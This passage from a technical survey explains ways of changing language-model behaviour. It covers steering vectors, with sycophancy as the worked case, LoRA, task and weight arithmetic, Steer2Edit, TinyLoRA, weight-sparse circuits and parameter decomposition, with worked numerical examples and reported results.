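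Four of the 320 sign-flipped averages did better than the real vector, enough to fail the strict test the researchers had set in advance. But flipping signs does not always produce an unrelated direction. In the worked example, reversing only the difference (1, 2) changes the average from (2, 1) to (1.33, −0.33), which still has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the original. In Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the sign-flipped averages had a similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. The four that did better than the real vector all had similarities above 0.8, so they are poor evidence that an unrelated direction would work as well.

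More telling is how little precision the effect required. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 directions by their similarity to the real vector:

| Average cosine similarity to the real vector | Average effect, as a share of the real vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction can be more than 70 degrees away from the real steering vector and still have nearly three quarters of its effect. So a vector that outperforms random directions may still not capture the intended trait exactly. This finding comes from an analysis of one behaviour in one layer of one model, which the researchers did after their planned tests.

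The average also hid failures on at least seven of the 128 questions, where the real vector moved the model towards sycophancy by 1.5 or more. On a new set of 1,024 factual claims, a vector of this kind still shifted Qwen's preferences but did not make Qwen's choices reliably more accurate. Vectors for two other models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gemma-3-27B, failed on both measures.

Luo and colleagues then gave Qwen and DeepSeek prompts in which the user was either right or wrong about a fact, and scored the answers in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering improved the scores in all four comparisons. When the user was right, it lowered the scores in three of the four, which suggests that the vector had made the model more contrary rather than more truthful. But in human ratings of freely written answers, steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user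 was wrong, without a loss when the user was right. Qwen improved by less than two points.

A vector that made a model continue English text in French passed the full test in both Qwen and DeepSeek, so the sycophancy vector's failure was not inevitable.

### Why too much strength damages the text

The model's later layers were trained on activations in a certain range, and a large steering vector can push the residual stream far outside that range. Anthropic suggests that adding a feature too strongly may put the model in internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical".

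Strong steering can do harm partly because the stream is normalised, or rescaled, before each layer reads it. Suppose two tokens have the streams (1, 3) and (3, −1). RMS normalisation turns these into (0.45, 1.34) and (1.34, −0.45). Adding the steering vector (2, 1) with a strength of 10 gives (21, 13) and (23, 9), which normalisation turns into (1.20, 0.74) and (1.32, 0.52). The distance between the normalised streams is now about an eighth of what it was without steering. The next layer's input therefore mostly reflects the steering vector and differs little from one token to the other. The model then writes a worse token, which becomes part of the text it continues from.

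Luo and colleagues give an approximation for weak steering. In this approximation, the change in the behaviour is proportional to the steering strength, while the KL divergence on unrelated text grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength doubles the intended effect but quadruples the divergence.

Anthropic found that steering any of the 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU scores, while stronger steering lowered them sharply and sometimes made the model unusable. This range depends on how Anthropic scales its features and does not carry over to other methods. Panickssery and colleagues also limited the steering strength after both GPT-4 and human readers noticed worse writing. They suggest that steering fewer tokens might allow a larger change at each one. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which steers models from one word towards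 another, measures this kind of damage as the rise in perplexity on unrelated text.

### Steering, prompting and further training

The obvious alternative to steering is to prompt the model to behave differently. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and training, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer.

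Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so an answer that talks about the bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

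They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering, out of 2 | Detection, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
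| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe (a direction trained only to detect) | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin, especially in the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. The difference between averages was the best detector but steered poorly, and the linear probe steered even worse. ReFT-r1 steers better than either because its direction is also trained to produce the wanted text. Causal tracing has a similar weakness to the difference between averages when used to guide editing.

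Jørgensen and Hansen argue that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders because poor labels led Wu and colleagues to steer with the wrong features. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature. With tags from several of the sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA did in the original benchmark, but still below prompting.

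This shows that some features steer well, but not that a user can find such a feature for any given concept. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their LoRA figure also comes from a different set of concepts. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

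Prompting has an advantage in *AxBench* because the models' developers trained them to follow instructions, and mentioning a topic is an easy instruction to follow. In the Llama 2 experiments, steering with a vector often added to the effect of a prompt, but those experiments measured the probability of choosing a particular answer rather than the quality of a whole text.

Panickssery and colleagues also compared steering with further training. GPT-4 rated how strongly the 7-billion-weight model's written answers showed each of seven behaviours, and training had the larger effect on five of them. For corrigibility, the rating rose from 2.8 out of 10 to 4.7 with steering, 6.5 with training and 7.3 with both. For sycophancy, training on multiple-choice answers lowered the rating in written answers from 0.6 to zero, while steering raised it to 1.3. The researchers had not tuned the training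 settings, so these figures may understate what training can do.

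## Permanent changes spread over whole matrices

Someone who always wants the same steering vector at the same strength can write it into the model's file. This has exactly the same effect as applying the vector with extra code while the model runs, which is how activation steering is normally done.

### A steering vector as a bias

Many matrices in neural networks come with a bias, a list of learned numbers that the model adds to the matrix's output whatever the input, so that y = Wx + b. The model adds the output of an MLP's down-projection to the residual stream, so adding the vector av to the stream at that point, at every token, gives the same result as changing the down-projection's bias from b to b + av.

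For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) turns the input (4, 5) into (13, 15). Adding (2, 1) to the output, either by steering or as a bias, changes it to (15, 16). Llama's down-projections have no bias, so an editor has to add one, and the software that runs the model has to support it. Changing W cannot have the same effect, because every matrix turns an input of zeros into an output of zeros, whereas steering makes that output (2, 1).

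The match is exact only if the steering applies to every token. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the user's prompt, while a bias would also affect how the model processes the prompt itself. The bias must also be in the module that writes to the stream. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that training a bias is not equivalent to training a steering vector if a further step acts on the bias before it reaches the stream.

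Some steering that depends on the input can also become a weight change. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use a quadratic formula to score how strongly a list of activations x shows a concept, and steer in the direction that raises the score fastest. This direction has the form Mx + c, where M is a matrix and c a constant vector. If x is the output Wh + b of a linear layer with input h, steering with strength a is the same as replacing W with (I + aM)W and b with (I + aM)b + ac. If M is zero, only the bias changes. They proved that no smooth score more complicated than a quadratic can be converted this way. In their tests on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, the method did at least as well as steering with a constant vector.

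Weight changes can still do things that steering cannot. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, point out that steering after a layer acts on the sum of the old residual stream and the MLP's output, so it can't always change one without changing the other. Suppose the stream contains the number x and the MLP adds x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The sum is 4 for x = 2 and −2 for x = −2. Doubling the MLP's output weights changes these sums to 6 and −2. Steering that multiplies the original sums by 1.5 gives 6 and −3. In practice the difference may be small. When Adila and colleagues trained input-dependent steering after each layer, its average accuracy was within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy from training the whole model.

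Even constant vectors can achieve a lot. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and the training algorithm made the correct ones more likely. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| What they trained | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
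|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| One vector per layer | 87.2% | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| LoRA | 85.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| All weights | 87.2% | 76.5% | 78.9% |

The jumps from near zero are less impressive than they look, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a special box, and much of the gain may come from learning that format. The first column is better evidence, because that model could already follow the format much of the time. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the training mostly strengthens reasoning skills the model already has.

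### Turning a steering direction into edits of heads and neurons

A bias pushes the residual stream the same way for every input. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering direction to find the parts of a model that already write along it or against it, and then edit only those parts. The method needs no training:

1. For the attention part and the MLP of each layer, subtract the average output for answers without a trait from the average output for answers with it. Scale the difference to a length of 1 and call it u.
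2. Treat each attention head's output matrix, and each neuron's column in the down-projection, as a separate component W. Calculate the cosine similarity g between u and the component's output for its average input. A positive g means that the component usually pushes towards the trait.
3. If g is between −t and t, leave the component alone. Otherwise set the edit's strength s to (|g| − t)/c, with the same sign as g. The constants t and c control how many components change and by how much. If both are 0.25, similarities of 0.2, 0.35 and −0.5 give strengths of 0, 0.4 and −1.
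4. Add the rank-one matrix s·upᵀ to W, where p is Wᵀu scaled to a length of 1.

Because of the choice of p, the edit multiplies the component's existing output along u by 1 + s/‖Wᵀu‖, where ‖Wᵀu‖ is the length of Wᵀu, and does not change the rest of the output. For the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), with u = (1, 0) and s = 0.4, Wᵀu is (2, 1), its length is 2.24, and the factor is 1.18. The input (4, 5) now gives (15.3, 15) instead of (13, 15). The input (1, −2) still gives (0, −6), because the component's output along u is zero. A steering vector along u would have raised the first number by the same amount in both cases.

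Sun and colleagues tested the method on truthfulness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. The model gets a question right if it gives a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. The last row is the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and common sense.

| Test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Unedited | AlphaEdit | Steer2Edit |
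|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 40.3% | 39.9% | 53.1% |
| Expert-FACTOR, a second truthfulness test | 41.5% | 40.7% | 54.2% |
| General tests | 65.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it is a method for editing facts and the researchers applied it to the MLP of a single layer, whereas Steer2Edit could change components in every layer. The comparison with steering is fairer. At the same performance on general tests, the researchers report that Steer2Edit beat the best of three steering methods by 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning.

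However, the rise in the truthfulness score from 40% to 53% does not by itself show that the model became better at telling true from false. Guessing at random between the two answers would score 50%. When the researchers removed the threshold, so that the method edited components indiscriminately, Llama-3 scored 0% on all three general tests but 58% on TruthfulQA, which is higher than its score after the successful edit.

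In the reasoning experiment, the trait was brevity, and the steering vectors came from comparing a model's shortest and longest solutions. The edit cut the average length of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. Sun and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable, but one of their checks suggests that the edit lowered it. With a variant of the edit that used a different row vector and barely shortened the reasoning, the model scored 97% on MATH-500 and 68% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92% and 44% with the standard edit.

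The successful edits for truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads, while shortening the reasoning required changes to neurons in many layers. This may be why the two steering methods that act on a single layer hardly shortened it.

### LoRA

All these methods except trained steering start with a direction that someone has to find. With LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a developer supplies examples or a way of scoring answers, and a training algorithm works out the change. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

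W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that the developer chooses. If W is 2,048 by 2,048 and r is 8, A and B have 8 × 2,048 numbers each, or 32,768 together. Their product is the same size as W, so training these 32,768 numbers changes all 4.2 million entries of W. The entries can't change independently, because the change to each is a sum of eight products, each multiplying a number from B by a number from A.

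BA is also a sum of eight rank-one matrices. For an input x, Ax gives eight numbers that measure how much of each row of A is present in x, and B turns these into a change in the output. The output stays the same for inputs at right angles to all eight rows. This is also true of ROME's single row, but here the training algorithm has to find suitable rows from the examples.

Subramanian and colleagues applied LoRA with r = 8 and α = 16 to the four attention matrices in each of OLMo-1B's 16 layers. They trained 2.1 million numbers for these 64 matrices, or 0.16% of the model's total. Training went through 2,251 science questions three times in batches of 16, for about 420 updates. This raised accuracy by about two to six percentage points, depending on the experiment, whereas training only the model's largest weights had reduced it to the level of guessing.

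LoRA mainly saves memory. The training algorithm Adam needs a gradient and two running averages for every number it trains, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that LoRA needs these only for the thin matrices. For OLMo-1B, this reduces the stored numbers from 3.8 billion to about 6 million. The frozen weights still have to fit in memory, and the whole model still has to run on every example. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trained numbers but only three times less memory on the graphics processors.

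After training, the developer can add BA to W once, and the model then runs as fast as before. The developer can instead keep the thin matrices in a separate file, which for OLMo-1B would take about 4 megabytes. *Tina* (2025), which uses LoRA to train a small reasoning model, notes that this lets developers switch the new behaviour on and off without storing a second full model. People also share these files, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing number of good public ones.

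This is the usual practical way to change a model's behaviour because the developer doesn't need to know which weights matter. A company that wants replies in its own tone can collect examples and let the algorithm work out how to change the 4.2 million entries in each matrix. The developer still doesn't know afterwards which weights matter, so they can find side effects only by testing for them.

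Training also needs enough good examples. Sun and colleagues trained models on the small sets of answers they had used to calculate their steering vectors, with at most a few hundred answers for truthfulness. Rank-1 LoRA had almost no effect. Training all the weights changed the behaviour more, but often made the models worse at other tasks.

### Adding and subtracting models

Once training has changed a model, the change itself is something one can add, subtract or scale. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls it a task vector and calculates it by subtracting every original weight from the matching weight after training:

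τ = θ(trained) − θ(original), θ(new) = θ + λτ

If training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in τ is 0.03. With λ = 1 the result is the trained model, with λ = 0.5 the weight becomes 0.515, and with λ = −1 it becomes 0.47. The paper uses negative values to weaken a behaviour and sums of task vectors to combine skills. It also builds analogies, which use the difference between two task vectors in place of training on a task with little data.

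The models should come from the same original. Theus and colleagues found that weights at the same position in two independently trained models were largely unrelated, so subtracting one model from the other would be as meaningless as blending them. Even with a shared original, two task vectors can change the same weights in different directions. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) says that methods for combining them do not yet produce a merged model that matches separately trained ones on every task.

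Analogies did worse in a recent test on image models. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) confirms that the full expression improves on the unedited model, but finds that one of its terms alone does equally well. The other terms changed accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the margin of error. There was little room for improvement, since even training directly on the missing task gained only two to three points.

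Contrastive weight steering applies the idea behind steering vectors to weights. Researchers train two copies of a model towards opposite behaviours, subtract one copy's weights from the other's, and add a multiple of the difference to the original model's weights. As with pairs of prompts, the subtraction tends to cancel out whatever the two copies share. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to models trained on contrasting styles, where the multiplier sets how strong the style is.

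In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used it to make models refuse requests for help with crime without refusing harmless ones. They trained one copy to begin its replies to harmful prompts with a refusal and the other to begin by agreeing. In one version, they changed all the down-projections. In the other, they first estimated which neurons most affected refusal and changed only those neurons' output weights, which make up less than 5% of the model. The table compares both versions with a steering vector that is always on and one that a detector switches on for suspicious prompts.

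| Method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.2% | 1.2% |
| Steering, always on | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| Steering with a detector | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Weight arithmetic, all down-projections | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Weight arithmetic, selected neurons | 83.6% | 2.6% |

Restricting the change to selected neurons removed most of the unwanted refusals in this model. In Gemma-3-4B it made almost no difference, with 2.8% of harmless requests refused instead of 3.0%. The detector worked about as well as selecting neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was unreliable in some other models. The figures may also overstate the advantage of the researchers' own method, because they limited refusals of harmless requests when choosing its strength and do not describe such a limit for the other methods.

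The edit for crime had little effect on Llama's general abilities. Its score on MMLU exam questions went from 63.1% to 64.1%, and its score on GSM8K went from 84.4% to 83.2%. The method was much less effective on requests for unqualified medical advice, where one edited model refused only 14% of them.

### Thirteen numbers that move billions of weights

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then solved 91% of GSM8K problems. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that useful edits have to change a great many weights.

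None of the 13 numbers is a weight of the model. In the researchers' method, TinyLoRA, each one controls a fixed pattern of changes:

W′ = W + vUΣPVᵀ

Here v is the trained number. U, Σ and V give the output directions, strengths and input directions of the two strongest rank-one components of W. P is a fixed random 2-by-2 matrix that determines how the pattern links the two input directions to the two output directions. The general formula allows several trained numbers, each with its own P.

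Suppose W has the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and P has the rows (0.5, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.1). Setting v to 0.1 changes the rows of W to (10.5, −0.2) and (0.03, 1.01). Doubling v doubles all four changes, and no value of v changes only one entry.

Several matrices also share the same number. The model has 28 layers with seven matrices each, or 196 in total. The researchers tested updates of 196, 49 and 13 numbers, which fits one number for every matrix, every four matrices and every 16. In the 13-number update, a typical number controls the changes to about half a billion weights, and all 13 together change about 6.5 billion. Editing 13 individual weights could affect at most 13 entries in the outputs of the edited matrices.

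Finding the 13 values took far more work than their size suggests. In each run, the model went through 7,500 problems three times and wrote four solutions to each problem on every pass, for a total of 90,000 solutions. The researchers tried seven learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

It is unclear how much the model improved. The paper's text gives the accuracy before training as 76%, but a table gives 88.2%, a figure taken from another group's work, so the gain is either 15 points or less than four. The average score on six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 numbers were trained and to 53.2% when 196 were trained, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trained. The 40.3% and 55.2% figures also come from the other group.

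The training method mattered a great deal. When Morris and colleagues trained the 13 numbers to imitate written solutions instead, accuracy reached only 83%. They argue that imitation makes the model learn every detail of the solutions, relevant or not, while marking four attempts right or wrong provides at most four bits of information. They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Sinii and colleagues' success with constant vectors fits this idea.

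If so, such a small update would be much less useful for teaching a model something new. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and their results varied by model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama for the same performance, possibly because it had seen similar problems in its original training. Larger models needed fewer numbers than smaller ones.

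Another recent experiment comes closer to editing weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that a language model edited 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B without using gradients, raising Qwen's score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper cautions that such an edit may come from search rather than from understanding what the weights do. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that the strongest models could write the weights of small working networks from scratch but could not yet repair language models.

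## Weights made readable enough to edit by hand

People have edited a transformer's weights by hand and changed its behaviour as they intended. This is a serious objection to the idea that hand-editing is impractical, but in the best-documented cases they either worked on a model built to have readable weights or changed a component spread across a whole matrix.

### Compiled transformers

A transformer's weights are easy to read if they come from a program that a person wrote. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. An instruction that changes each token's value separately becomes an MLP, and one that gathers values from other tokens becomes an attention head. The compiler gives each variable directions in the residual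 stream that no other variable uses.

One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 numbers, 12 for the input and two for variables. An MLP sets the first variable to 1 at every "x" and to 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages that variable over the tokens so far and writes the result to the second. For the text "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. To compute the fraction for "a" instead, an editor could change one letter of the program and recompile it, or move the weights that link "x" to the first variable so that they link "a" to it.

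This works only if someone can write the program, and nobody knows how to write one that continues any text as well as a language model does. Compiled models also use many more dimensions than they need, because each variable gets its own. When Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress a compiled model's residual stream into fewer dimensions, the model lost its unnecessary features and kept the less important of the rest in superposition. This made the model harder to read, because those features now shared dimensions.

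### Training with nearly all weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI let training find the program but forced the result to be simpler. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. The share of nonzero weights shrank gradually, usually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

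In an ordinary MLP, every neuron takes input from every number in the residual stream. In these models, a neuron takes input from only a few, which leaves little room for accidental connections like the one from "IN" to "utions". A later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says the method's big advantage is the certainty that there are no interference weights, and its "terrible cost" is the expense of training.

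One of these models is the sparse Python model in which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for 15% of the nonzero weights. One of its neurons is active on numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two and three digits. Someone who wanted the neuron to ignore three-digit numbers would at least know which weights to try first.

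### How a sparse model closes a quotation

To find out how the models work, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could perform the task, which they call a circuit. They gave a switch to every neuron, every channel of an attention head, and every place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a part off froze it at its average value over the training text. A training algorithm set the switches to keep both the loss on the task and the number of active parts low. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

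On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, neuron 985 is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Neuron 460 is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
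2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the output of neuron 985 as its key. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the tokens in between.
3. The head uses the output of neuron 460 as its value, so it copies the kind of mark to the last token.
4. A positive number there raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative one raises the score of a single mark.

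Suppose neuron 460 contributes 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one. Reversing the sign of its output weight to the residual stream would swap the two numbers, and the model should then close strings with the wrong mark. An editor could predict the effect of this one-weight change by reading the circuit. But the change could have side effects, because the two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only nine of them.

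Other circuits are harder to separate from the rest of the model. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a sparse model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In a text of 10 tokens, two brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1. But in 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake, and that dense models of similar ability make it too. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

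Predicting errors on new texts is good evidence that the explanation is right, but it does not make the circuit easy to edit. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The simple explanation also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 connections.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can carry out about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip either multiplies mostly zeros or uses its slower units. Gao and colleagues think that better software could narrow the gap but that sparse models can never be as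 efficient as dense ones.

They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes this as a challenge. Kimi K3.1 Pro has at least tens of thousands of times that many weights.

OpenAI sees two ways forward: making such training more efficient, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. As a first attempt at extraction, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they changed one activation that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated the change for the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The same method had a weaker effect on whether it ended a line with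 a colon. Both experiments changed the dense model's activations, as in steering, and left its weights unchanged.

### Circuits that the full model may not use

An editor who relies on a circuit also needs to know that the full model uses it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, but the search could find circuits that the full model was not using.

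In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that predicts "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. No model would have learned this from ordinary text, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. Predicting "he" or "she" correctly took about 10 parts. Switching off the right combination of parts can evidently make a model do things that the whole model never does.

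Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model has to continue with "him". The model can get this right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, for which both rules work. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. But many of the circuits the search found were almost always wrong on these sentences. Someone who edited the model based on one of these circuits would be changing a mechanism the model does not normally use.

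Drori concludes that the search method is at fault and that sparse training may still be promising. The experiments also froze parts at zero instead of at their averages. This gave smaller circuits but, Drori acknowledges, may have made them less faithful. The evidence for Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is stronger than for most circuits, because the circuit predicted mistakes in the full model.

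A parameter decomposition researcher who replied to Drori's post describes the same problem in that field. If one removes many parts at once, their effects can cancel out in just the way needed to produce the right answer. The researcher recommends removing randomly chosen subsets, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible.

### Splitting an ordinary model into subcomponents

Parameter decomposition starts with a model that someone has trained in the usual way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

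W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent has one vector V that reads from the matrix's input and one vector U that writes to its output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition. An extra term holds any part of the matrix that the subcomponents do not reproduce.

A matrix can be split into a sum of pieces in many ways. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) is the sum of one piece with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). It is also the sum of a piece with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and a piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either split, but its inputs can. Suppose every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or of (1, −1). Then one piece of the second split gives zero for each input and can be ignored, while both pieces of the first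 split are always needed.

Bushnaq and colleagues look for a way to split the weights into subcomponents so that each input needs as few of them as possible. They train a second network to estimate each subcomponent's importance at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the importance is 0, multiplying the subcomponent by any number between 0 and 1 should not change the model's predictions. If it is 1, the subcomponent has to stay as it is.

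This must hold for any combination of unneeded subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some number and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone could ruin the prediction, so both should count as important. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training the researchers test random ones and use gradients to search for the most damaging one, as measured by KL divergence. They call the method VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition.

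They applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on general text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use. An average token needed 205 of these, or about 2%. Many had a role that a person could describe, such as responding to unclosed brackets.

The split does not fully reproduce the model. With all the subcomponents, the loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only those that the second network scored as important at each token, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model reached losses in that range after 8% to 12% of its training.

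A harder test is how the predictions hold up when the search for damaging combinations runs for longer:

| Steps in the search for a damaging combination | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents completely changes what the model predicts. Bushnaq and colleagues would not want perfect robustness, because someone searching hard enough can combine tiny, meaningless effects into a large one. But they believe a much more robust decomposition is possible. They are unsure how much robustness is needed before explanations of single predictions can be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

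### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues then used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. They wanted it to complete every emoticon as a surprised face by predicting "o" after the eyes, as in ":o". The edit had to depend on context rather than simply link the colon to the letter "o", because most colons are not part of emoticons.

In the down-projection of the third layer, they found six subcomponents that were active on the first character of an emoticon and had little or no activity elsewhere, even on the same character in other contexts. They chose one of the six, number 2359, and replaced its write vector U with

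−α u / ‖u‖

Here u is the vector for "o" in the unembedding matrix, ‖u‖ is its length, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit left the read vector V unchanged, so the subcomponent still responded to the same contexts but wrote something different.

The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's reading of its input, Vᵀx, is negative at emoticons. If the reading is −2 and the old write vector is (1, 0), the subcomponent adds (−2, 0) to the residual stream before the edit. If "o" has the direction (0, 1) and α = 3, the new write vector is (0, −3), and the subcomponent adds (0, 6), which raises the score of "o". At a colon in a recipe, where the reading might be 0.01, it adds only (0, −0.03).

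This edit is a rank-one update to a matrix with about 2.4 million weights, so it generally changes nearly all of them. ROME edits have the same form, but ROME calculates its row from the key for a particular subject. Here the row was already one of the model's subcomponents, and the researchers only had to decide what it should write.

For comparison, they trained LoRA on the same matrix. Each training example contained an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side of it. The training rewarded predicting "o" after the eyes and penalised changes to the other predictions. They then used KL divergence to measure how much each method changed the model's other predictions when both methods gave "o" the same probability. They measured this on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on general text.

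- With 10 examples, LoRA caused less disturbance near emoticons than the hand edit did, but more on text in general.
- With 947 examples, LoRA caused less disturbance in both places.

Training therefore worked better than the hand edit once it had enough examples, even on a task that suited the hand edit. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked", because they chose emoticons after noticing that the model had a few subcomponents for them and little else. The test also favoured the hand edit by measuring success at the tokens where subcomponent 2359 matters, so any emoticons that this subcomponent misses would not count against the edit.

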